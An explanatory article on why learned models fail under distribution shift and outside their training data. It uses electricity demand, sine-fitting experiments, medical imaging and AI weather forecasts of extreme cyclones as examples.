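# Why learned models fail far from their training data, and how distribution shift compounds over time

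## What does it mean for a model to leave its training data?

A learned model is a function fitted to observations of a system, in order to predict the system or act in it. Fitting compares the function's outputs with recorded outcomes, so it can check the function only at recorded inputs. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the cases on which people later use it. A model that is accurate on new data from the same distribution as its training data can still be inaccurate after a shift. Shifts tend to build up over time because the world keeps changing and a model's predictions sometimes become its next inputs.

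For example, imagine a model that predicts a day's peak electricity demand from its maximum temperature, trained only on days between 0 and 30 °C. The true relation is roughly U-shaped: people use more power when it is cold and when it is hot. *Air-conditioning adoption and electricity demand highlight climate change mitigation–adaptation tradeoffs* (Colelli, Sue Wing and De Cian, 2023) found this pattern in Europe. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) describes hourly demand in Texas with one parabola below 18.5 °C and another above it. The Texas curve gives about 56,700 megawatts at 30 °C and about 84,800 at 40 °C. The imagined model has no data on this increase of about 50%.

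A power grid is also a good example of a complex system, a term with no agreed definition. *What is a complex system?* (Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, 2011) reviews attempts to define it and argues that some of the usual criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient. For prediction, four features matter most. A grid has many interacting parts, so the possible combinations of conditions far outnumber the recorded ones. It has feedback, because high demand raises prices, and prices change what generators and customers do next. It has regimes, since a warmer day lowers demand in a Texas winter but raises it in a Texas summer. And some of its parts adapt, as when people buy air conditioners after a heatwave.

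*Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the temperature in Britain reached a record 37.7 °C, wholesale electricity prices passed £500 per megawatt-hour, and the grid operator issued its first summertime request for extra generating capacity. Requests for home air conditioning more than quadrupled. A model trained only on days up to 30 °C would have had no example of such a day.

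### Distributions, support and expected error

Let the input (temperature) be $x$ and the outcome (demand) be $y$. The training distribution, $p$, is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. The deployment distribution, $q$, produces the cases that come up in use. Nobody observes either one directly. The modeller has a finite sample from $p$, and often has only inputs from $q$, because the outcomes arrive later.

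A loss scores a single prediction, such as by squaring the gap between predicted and actual demand. Expected error is the average loss over a distribution. Hardt and Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), explains it as the total error a fixed function makes across a population, divided by the population's size. A model can therefore have a different expected error under $p$ than under $q$, and ordinary training aims to reduce the error under $p$.

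The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability, here 0 to 30 °C. Extrapolation is prediction outside the training distribution's support. "Out-of-distribution" is a looser term. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) applies it to any problem in which the training and test distributions differ. Engineers also apply it to a single input that looks unlike those $p$ tends to produce, and call familiar inputs in-distribution. A 29 °C day is hard to classify because it is inside the support, but the training data may include only a handful of examples near that temperature.

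### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The joint probability of an input and an outcome factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses them to sort the kinds of shift:

$$p(x,y) = p(y\mid x)\,p(x) = p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, summers get hotter, but a 29 °C day still produces the same demand as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

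A small change in an average can greatly change how often extremes occur. If a summer day's maximum temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, warming the mean by 2 °C raises the share of days above 30 °C from 2.3% to 6.7% and more than quadruples the share above 34 °C. Observed changes are similar in size. Tabahriti, reporting on the annual climate review of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, writes that the number of days above 30 °C in London has more than quadrupled since 1961–1990. The Met Office's *Summer 2026 provisionally hottest on record for the UK* (2026) estimates that human-induced climate change made that season's mean temperature about 130 times more likely.

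Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, high-demand days might become more common while the mix of temperatures among them does not change. The idea fits naturally in medicine, where a disease can spread without its symptoms changing. It fits electricity less well, since weather drives demand and hotter summers would alter the mix. Label shift changes the relation between temperature and demand that the model has learned. Suppose that 10% of training days have high demand, that 30% of those are hot, and that 5% of the other days are hot. Then high demand occurs on 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), or 40%, of hot days. If high-demand days double to 20% of the total, the figure rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%, and a model that still gives hot days a 40% chance of high demand is wrong.

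Concept drift is a change over time in $p(y\mid x)$, and for electricity demand the obvious cause is air conditioning. In *The impact of heatwave-driven air conditioning adoption on electricity demand*, Semmelmann and vom Scheidt (2025) simulated the German heatwave day of 2 July 2025 with air conditioners in 35% of households instead of 19%. The extra air conditioners added 12.9 gigawatts to the actual 7 pm demand of 61.3 gigawatts, an increase of 21%. Assuming that people switch them on at a higher temperature reduced the increase to 9.5 gigawatts. The simulation kept the day's temperatures the same, so a model whose only input is temperature would miss the entire increase. Colelli and colleagues found a similar effect using recorded demand. They estimated that in Europe a day above 33 °C raises peak load by 14% where a fifth of households have air conditioning, and by 36% where 70% do.

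Forecasters often assume this problem doesn't arise, sometimes because they lack data. *Heterogeneous climate change impacts on electricity demand in world cities circa mid-century* projects demand under a warmer climate but holds each city's response to temperature at its present level, which treats climate change as pure covariate shift. The paper lists the possible change in that response as perhaps its most important caveat.

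Whether something counts as concept drift depends partly on what the modeller chose to measure. If the modeller adds air-conditioner ownership as a second input, its spread becomes covariate shift. The relation of temperature and ownership to demand may be stable while only ownership changes. Adding this input helps less if every training example comes from a country with ownership near 19%, because 35% then lies outside the support of the training data. Colelli and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling data from European countries and Indian states with very different incomes, climates and ownership rates.

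### Reweighting by the density ratio

Under covariate shift there is an exact link between the two expected errors. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's average loss at temperature $x$. Multiply and divide by $p(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \int \ell(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ell(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Under covariate shift, deployment error is training error with each case reweighted by the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which measures how much more common that case has become. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2023), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, credit this result to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who published it in 2000. Under label shift, the ratio depends only on the outcome, $q(y)/p(y)$ (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026). Concept drift changes $\ell(x)$ itself, so deployment error can't be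 calculated by reweighting the old losses.

Suppose the imagined model has an error of 10 on the hottest 1% of its training days and an error of 1 on the rest, and that days that hot then become 40% of the cases it is used on. This might happen if an operator consults the model only in high summer, though a warming climate would not cause it alone.

| Days | Error | Share in training | Share in deployment | Density ratio |
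|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest | 10 | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| All others | 1 | 99% | 60% | 0.61 |

The average error is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09 in training and 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 1 = 4.6 in deployment, more than four times as much. The model is the same in both cases. It was always bad on hot days, but they were too rare in training to raise the average much.

Real forecasts have the same weakness. Abubakkar and colleagues note that modern neural forecasters routinely err by less than 2% on normal days. They also report that traditional statistical forecasts materially underestimated the jump in electricity demand when Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, and that this error contributed to cascading outages and more than 200 deaths. In *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand*, a study of South Korea, Nam and Seo (2025) likewise say that existing econometric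 methods often significantly underestimate demand in extreme temperatures.

We can also use the identity to train a model, by weighting each example by its ratio and fitting the model to the weighted data. Kato and colleagues point out that the weighting matters less if the family of functions contains the true relation, because an ordinary fit with enough data then finds the best function for both distributions. If the family is too simple, the best fit depends on where the data lie. For example, a straight line fitted to a U-shaped curve slopes down when most days are cold and up when most are hot.

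Weighting the days this way reduces the effective amount of data. Ten years of records is about 3,650 days, of which about 36 are in the hottest 1%. In the example, each of those counts 40 times, and by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), the ten years are equivalent to about 223 equally weighted days. The modeller must also estimate the ratio, and Kato and colleagues warn that estimating two densities separately and dividing one by the other magnifies the errors in both. Their analysis assumes that the ratio has an upper limit, but under the bell curve above it grows without limit as the temperature rises. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses this harder case.

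### Where the training data stop

At 37.7 °C the imagined model's $p(x)$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined, and there are no hot days on record to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) states the general result that when the training data do not cover the deployment cases, no method can reliably estimate the deployment error without further assumptions.

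They give a small geometric example that is easy to restate in terms of weather. Suppose every warm day on record was dry and had high demand, while every cool day was humid and had low demand. One model attributes high demand to warmth and another attributes it to dryness, and both are right about every recorded day. The next year, the warm days are humid and the cool days are dry. If warmth is the real cause, the warmth model is now right every time and the dryness model is wrong every time, but no one could have known which to pick from the old records and the new weather readings.

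Each reading in this example is within its recorded range, but the combination is new. Checking that every input lies between its old minimum and maximum is therefore not enough. Johansson and colleagues observe that overlap becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows.

Assumptions can fill the gap, and they may be good ones. Abubakkar and colleagues penalise their model in training when its predictions stray too far from the Texas parabolas or jump implausibly from one hour to the next, and these constraints cut its root-mean-square error by 14.7%. But the Texas records stop at 43.1 °C, and a parabola keeps getting steeper beyond that. In India, Colelli and colleagues found that the response of peak load to temperature begins to level off above 36 °C. A modeller with data only up to 30 °C could defend either a parabola or a curve that levels off, and the forecast for the hottest day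 of the year would depend on that choice.

### Where shift comes from

In the cases so far, shift occurs because the world changes while the model stays the same, as when the climate warms or households buy appliances. Shift can also come from the model's own outputs. A forecasting model may use its predicted demand for noon as an input when predicting demand for one o'clock, so an early mistake affects later predictions. People or optimisers that respond to the model can also cause shift. A factory owner who reads a forecast of scarce power may close for the afternoon and so prevent the shortage. A program that searches for the cheapest generating plan will tend to favour plans whose cost the model underestimates. Feeding predictions back or acting on them can therefore move a model away from its training data even if nothing else changes.

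## Why can a model that fits its data well be wrong outside it?

A finite set of observations fits many functions, and those functions can differ wildly wherever nobody has looked. Take the sine function and this polynomial:

$$x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\frac{x^7}{5040}+\frac{x^9}{362880}$$

The sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial follows the sine closely near zero, and at $x=\pi$ the two differ by only about 0.007. Someone with slightly noisy measurements between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ could easily mistake one for the other. But they differ by about 11.9 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$, although the sine always stays between −1 and 1.

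Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, used this pair to test neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units with numerical weights that training adjusts. They trained two identical networks on noise-free sine values between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then measured their errors between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. One network received $x$ and the other received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The errors below are percentages of the average size of the true values, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

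| Input to the network | Error inside the window | Error outside, if the truth is the sine | Error outside, if the truth is the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The two networks do equally well inside the window, but outside it the first does worse than a constant zero. The second does well there because sine and cosine repeat. An input of 5 gives the same pair of numbers as an input of about −1.28, which lies inside the window, so no input is new to the network. This helps only if the true function is periodic. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network would have been about as wrong as the first. Aguilar and colleagues also trained the raw-input network on values of the polynomial. It continued that curve outside the window in much the same way as it had continued the periodic one, and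 its error against the polynomial was 100.5%.

Statisticians call a process identifiable if enough data would single it out. Here the process may be identifiable inside the window, but its continuation outside is not. The experimenters' choice of inputs, which they based on their knowledge of sines, determined how the model continued the process.

### A limit on any test

Aguilar and colleagues put a number on this ambiguity. Suppose that one of two known candidate functions is true, and that inside the training window they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (as a root-mean-square average). We have $n$ measurements from the window, each with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A test is any rule that looks at the measurements and names a candidate. Their Proposition 1 states that for every test

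$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr(\text{the test names } k \mid k \text{ is true})\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In other words, no test can succeed on both candidates with a probability above the right-hand side.

The proof first treats the inputs as fixed, so each candidate predicts a list of $n$ outcomes. Noise scatters the measurements around the correct list. The best possible test picks the list nearer the measurements, and it errs when noise pushes them more than halfway towards the wrong list. The distance between the lists is typically at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, and half of this bound, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, is the quantity inside $\Phi$. An averaging step extends the result to randomly drawn inputs.

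With 100 measurements, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the quantity is $10\times0.01/0.2=0.5$, and $\Phi(0.5)$ is about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Raising the ceiling to 95% would take about 1,080 measurements. The ceiling also applies to cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between models. A modeller repeatedly holds back part of the data and checks the predictions on it, but that part comes from the same window as the rest.

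When the noise is small, the ceiling rises to nearly 100%, so it no longer restricts anything. At $\sigma=0.001$, for example, 100 measurements could separate the same two candidates almost perfectly. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their sine experiment, which had no noise. The proposition therefore doesn't explain the 155.9%.

In practice, the difficulty remains even without noise, because training normally searches a large family of models for any with a low error, rather than comparing two candidates specified in advance. In 300 trials on the sine, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among four sets of inputs. It picked sine and cosine in 244 trials and a set of polynomial terms in the other 56. When they instead validated on a strip just beyond the training data, they got the right choice every time. This method is useful if a modeller can spare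 the outermost data, but it works only because the strip lies outside the training window.

Some candidates also agree exactly inside the window. For example, one function might be zero everywhere, while another is zero up to the window's edge and then rises. Here $\varepsilon=0$, so the ceiling is 50% no matter how many measurements we have or how precise they are. In the electricity example, a parabola and a curve that departs from it only above 30 °C are such a pair.

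The model that fits its data better can have the larger error outside it. In another experiment, on a periodic function of several variables, Aguilar and colleagues supplied sine and cosine inputs with the frequency wrong by 10%. The error inside the window was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 they got with the correct frequency. Outside the window, the error was 0.258 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the correct one.

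### Equal test scores, different models

The same thing happens among models from a single training procedure, not just among different equations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights, then determine which model it returns.

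Their simplest case is a simulated epidemic for which the model's equations are exactly right. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits a disease with $\beta=1.1$ and $D=1$ as well as one with $\beta=0.15$ and $D=20$. By the standard formula for this model, the first disease peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues found that fits to the same early data could give peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the fitting algorithm's starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

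In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 large neural networks of a common type, ResNet-50, to classify labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, changing only the random seed. Their accuracies on ordinary test photographs were almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

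The fall in the average and the growth in the spread are separate problems. All 50 networks were bad at pixelated images, perhaps only because these are hard to recognise after training on clean ones. The spread shows that networks can look alike in ordinary training and testing but still differ in ways that matter under shift.

In medicine, this can affect patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the seed. The two models they compared in detail had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth, unseen type. The sample was only 287 images, but a difference in spread that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). They also built 1,000 linear models that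 predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, and their ranking there correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on people of other backgrounds.

The same kind of spread appeared six years later in the 2026 work described above. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to spot tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, was 0.998 on the training hospitals but 0.754 on a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.059 across five seeds. Hospitals stain their tissue samples differently, which is irrelevant to whether a sample contains a tumour. When the researchers converted every image to one standard set of stain colours, the AUC at the new hospital rose to 0.984 and the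 standard deviation fell to 0.001.

### Shortcut features

A feature such as the colour of a stain can help a model on its training data without having much to do with the disease. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning, a term that D'Amour and colleagues trace to work by Geirhos and others in 2020.

In the best-known medical case, recounted by D'Amour and colleagues, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical markings that doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. The markings were excellent evidence in the training images because they reflected a doctor's opinion and perhaps information that the photograph lacked. The most accurate possible model for those images therefore has to use them. In deployment, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so doctors have not yet marked the lesions.

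More images from the same clinics or a different seed would not fix this, because using the ink reduces the test error. In underspecification, by contrast, a sound model with an equally good score exists, but the training procedure does not favor it. The two problems can also occur together. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are, combining five seeds for the initial training on general text with twenty for the later training on the task. All of them agreed well with human ratings. But associations between gender and occupation were a shortcut available to every model, and chance determined how much each one used it. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

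### How the type of model chooses the continuation

The training data don't determine what a model should predict outside their range, so its predictions there depend on the model's form. A decision tree, for example, splits the input range at a series of thresholds and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each piece. Every input beyond the last threshold falls into the last piece, so the tree makes the same prediction for all of them.

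How a neural network extrapolates depends on its activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its input. A very common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces joined at bends, and beyond the last bend it must be linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied two-layer ReLU networks in an idealised setting with infinitely many units. They proved that the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and that the difference between the two shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks, predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the data, where linear fits to them had an $R^2$ above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect line). The networks therefore failed to continue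 quadratics, cosines and square roots.

Even when the true function is linear, a model may be wrong outside its training data unless those data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin. It can fail if one input variable never varied in training or only took positive values. They connect this to shortcuts. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the collection lacks some combinations of animal and background, so the guarantee does not apply.

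Networks with the S-shaped tanh or sigmoid activations level off instead. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that the output of a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves further in either direction. This makes these networks good at continuing curves that also level off. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could continue a tanh curve if the training range was wide enough, but not the other functions tested.

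Suppose the extra electricity demand for cooling, in suitable units, equals the square of the number of degrees above 20 °C, and a modeller has data spread evenly from 20 to 30 °C. The table gives idealised predictions for a 40 °C day from models that fit those data.

| Continuation above 30 °C | Prediction at 40 °C |
|---|---|
| The same parabola (the truth) | 400 |
| A straight line with the slope reached at 30 °C | 300 |
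| Level from 30 °C on | 100 |
| Back to the average of the training data | 33 |

If demand levelled off in extreme heat, as Colelli and colleagues found it begins to do in India, the parabola could be the worst of the four.

Large networks often behave somewhat as the last row describes. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets, using inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as noisy photographs or sketches. The less familiar the inputs, the closer the predictions moved to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single best answer for a model that ignores its input. For a classifier, this means assigning each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

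Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the layer below by a matrix of weights, and training shapes these matrices to respond to patterns common in the training data. Kang and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and they found that in trained networks these add up to roughly the best constant guess. They measured both effects in small image networks and proved a version for a simplified type of ReLU network.

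A model could show both this behaviour and the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, even though a line grows without limit, because the two groups changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues made them larger and larger, which also scales up the signal, while Kang and colleagues kept them at a normal size and made their content strange.

The drift towards a constant can be useful. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. Guessing a class at random scores $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ on average, so a network that predicts the score of each option comes to favour abstaining as its inputs become stranger. An ordinary classifier under the same drift almost never abstained, because abstaining wasn't an option in its training. But a forecast that slid back towards average demand would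 be dangerous for an operator planning for a heatwave. The drift also fails for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet predict when, or how strongly, it will occur.

Pretraining on other data can also determine how a model extends a pattern beyond the data it is given. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine values to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series. Without further training, its error outside the window was 8.9%. When they gave it the polynomial's values, it still predicted something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8%. Pretraining had given the model a strong bias toward waves, which suited the sine but not the polynomial.

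Better inputs alone are often not enough to make a model accurate outside its training data. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to $a^{1.5}M^{-0.5}$, where $a$ is the size of its orbit and $M$ the mass of its star. Taking logarithms makes this relation linear. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested them on 481 planets further out. A network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 79.0%. Giving it logarithms reduced the error only to 60.9%. A linear fit to the same logarithms had an error of 3.8%, with exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. The network fitted the inner planets well, but nothing in its design made it continue the linear relation further out.

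### Is prediction in high dimensions always extrapolation?

This assumes that we can tell whether a point lies inside or outside the region covered by the training data. That is easy with one input variable, but researchers have debated how to do it with thousands.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation otherwise. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions: as $d$ grows, a new point almost never lands in the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion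 points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made a similar observation, explaining that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface.

Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through a trained network and kept 30 of the 512 numbers it computed for each image. Only 1% of the test images fell in the hull of the training images. Keeping only 10 numbers raised this to 90%. They conclude that current models nearly always extrapolate in this sense, and that this is not something to avoid, because the models perform very well.

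The objections varied. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found that most test samples do lie in the training hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, where the final decision takes place. He also found that a sample's closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than whether it was in the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends the hull definition. It rejects the idea that high dimension makes leaving the hull a technicality, because the model is still using its function in a region where it had no data around it. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) takes a middle position, citing evidence that models make more mistakes outside the hull without treating every point there as out-of-distribution.

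Much of this is a dispute about the word "extrapolation". If new cases come from the training distribution, held-out testing measures the expected error, whether or not the cases fall inside the hull. So the distribution hasn't necessarily shifted just because nearly every test image is outside the hull. The hull can also include gaps in the data. If a model is trained only on days of 0–10 °C and 20–30 °C, a 15 °C day is inside the hull even though the training data include no such day. Leaving the support of the training distribution is a narrower and more worrying kind of extrapolation than leaving the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues do not show that models routinely perform well when it happens.

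*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes new points that lie in the same flat space as the data from points outside it, and calls prediction for the latter hyperpolation. If air-conditioner ownership is exactly 19% in every training example, predicting for a higher rate is hyperpolation. Because ownership never varies in the data, even the direction of its effect is a guess. Xu and colleagues' networks failed on linear functions for the same reason, when one input stayed fixed in the training data.

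### What general bounds can promise

If closeness to the training data matters, it is natural to look for a guarantee that depends on distance. Most theory of this kind takes the form

$$\text{deployment error}\;\le\;\text{training-distribution error}+\text{distance between the distributions}$$

sometimes with a further term. Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the classic version for classification. For a classifier $h$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$, with error measured as the share of wrong answers, it states

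$$\text{err}_q(h)\;\le\;\text{err}_p(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(p,q)+\lambda$$

Here $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two classifiers in the family can change from $p$ to $q$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on $p$ and $q$ that any single classifier in the family achieves, so it is small if one classifier does well on both.

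The middle term is small when the family is simple or the shift is slight. But suppose that all training days are below 30 °C, all deployment days are above it, and the family contains two classifiers that agree on every cool day and disagree on every hot one. Their disagreement rate is then 0 in training and 1 in deployment, so the upper bound on the error is at least 100%. The bound is this loose because the training data can't distinguish between the two classifiers, which is also why the continuation was unidentifiable.

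Other versions use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They assume that neither the true function nor the model changes faster than some maximum rate. Suppose temperatures were spread evenly over 0–30 °C and are now spread evenly over 0–40 °C. Stretching every value by a third turns the first distribution into the second with the smallest average move, 5 °C. If true demand and the model's prediction can each change by up to 4,000 megawatts per degree, the gap between them can change by up to 8,000 megawatts per degree, and the bound allows the average error to rise by $8{,}000\times5=40{,}000$ megawatts. For comparison, total demand at 30 °C on the Texas curve is only about 56,700 megawatts.

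Collecting more data from the old range would reduce the first term of the bound but would not change the 40,000. More input variables make the problem worse, because stretching the range of each of $d$ inputs by a fraction $\delta$ makes the Wasserstein distance grow like $\delta\sqrt{d}$ (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026, *Into the Danger Zone*). Because these bounds hold for almost any function, they have to allow for the worst one.

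### When extrapolation provably works

Adcock and colleagues point out that models in scientific computing often do much better than this. They trained standard networks on an engineering formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on the equations of fluid flow. As they added data from the original range, the error on strongly shifted inputs kept falling, though more slowly than the error within that range. Their theorems offer an explanation for a particular class of functions.

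The functions must be holomorphic, meaning that around every point they equal a convergent power series, even when the inputs are complex numbers. Such a function can't have a kink or a sudden change of formula. Its values on a small interval determine its continuation, so two such functions can't agree on the interval and differ outside it. How far a model can safely extrapolate depends on how far the function stays holomorphic in the complex plane. For example, $1/(1+x^2)$ is smooth for every real $x$ but blows up at the imaginary number $i$. With data from −1 to 1, the one-variable theory therefore guarantees convergence only up to $|x|=\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The sine has no such limit because it doesn't blow up at any complex number.

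Noise in the data can cause large errors outside the window, because a polynomial of degree 9 can stay between −1 and 1 throughout the window and reach 70,226 at twice the window's width. An error of 0.001 in the fit could then become an error of 70. A modeller can avoid this instability by using lower degrees, but with one input the model is then much less accurate, because its error falls as a power of the amount of data instead of exponentially.

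Adcock and colleagues found that functions of very many inputs can avoid this loss. For such functions, the error falls only as a power of the amount of data even inside the training range, so there is less to lose by requiring stability. Their theorem covers training inputs spread evenly over a box and deployment inputs from anywhere in a larger one. The function's sensitivity to its successive inputs must fade quickly enough that only a limited number of inputs matter much. The function must also have enough extra smoothness, counted over all inputs together, to offset the enlargement of the box. If both conditions hold, and the box grows by the same factor in every direction, the error outside falls at the same rate as the error inside, for any deployment distribution within the larger box.

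The required smoothness allowance rises steeply with distance from the training data. Suppose we want the error to halve each time the amount of data doubles, ignoring logarithmic factors. By their formula, extending every input's range by 10% requires an allowance about 2.8 times the function's total sensitivity, while doubling every range requires about 51 times that sensitivity.

These results have limits, which are stated in the paper. Holomorphy is a strong assumption, although the solutions of many families of physical equations satisfy it. The networks in the theorems are handcrafted to imitate polynomials, with only the last layer free to take any values, and they do no better than the polynomials would. Computing the estimator exactly would require solving a separate fitting problem for every admissible set of polynomial terms, which is impractical. Measurement errors also still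 grow. At the rate in the last example, if the errors are up to one part in a million, the guaranteed accuracy is about one part in ten thousand, up to a constant factor.

The theorem doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because it assumes away most of the rival functions that make extrapolation ambiguous. A modeller has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the system, because a finite set of measurements can't establish it. That may be possible for the solution of a well-understood equation, but it is less likely for electricity demand. If a grid operator cuts off customers once the temperature pushes demand past a limit, the demand curve has a jump at that temperature, and readings from cooler days don't show it.

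## Do learned models of weather, climate and other dynamical systems cope with unseen conditions?

The atmosphere follows well-understood physical equations, so it is one of the better candidates for extrapolation. Physics-based forecasts solve approximate versions of those equations. AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, and most contain no equations of motion. They usually train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that they also tend to start from conditions estimated by a physics-based system, so they still depend on physics-based modelling. Their average accuracy now rivals or beats that of the best physics-based forecasts, but that average mostly reflects ordinary weather.

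### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In the cleanest test, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts global weather in six-hour steps, on ERA5 data for 1979–2015. For one version, they removed every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. To control for the smaller dataset, they trained another version for which they removed a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting weights and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023.

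One of these was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. The versions trained on all the data or on the random three quarters predicted this fairly well, though about a day late. Almost all of their 255 forecasts went below 970 hectopascals, the Category 5 threshold in ERA5. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals. The results for the other 19 storms were similar. If a forecast started when a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the familiar range. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in image and text models.

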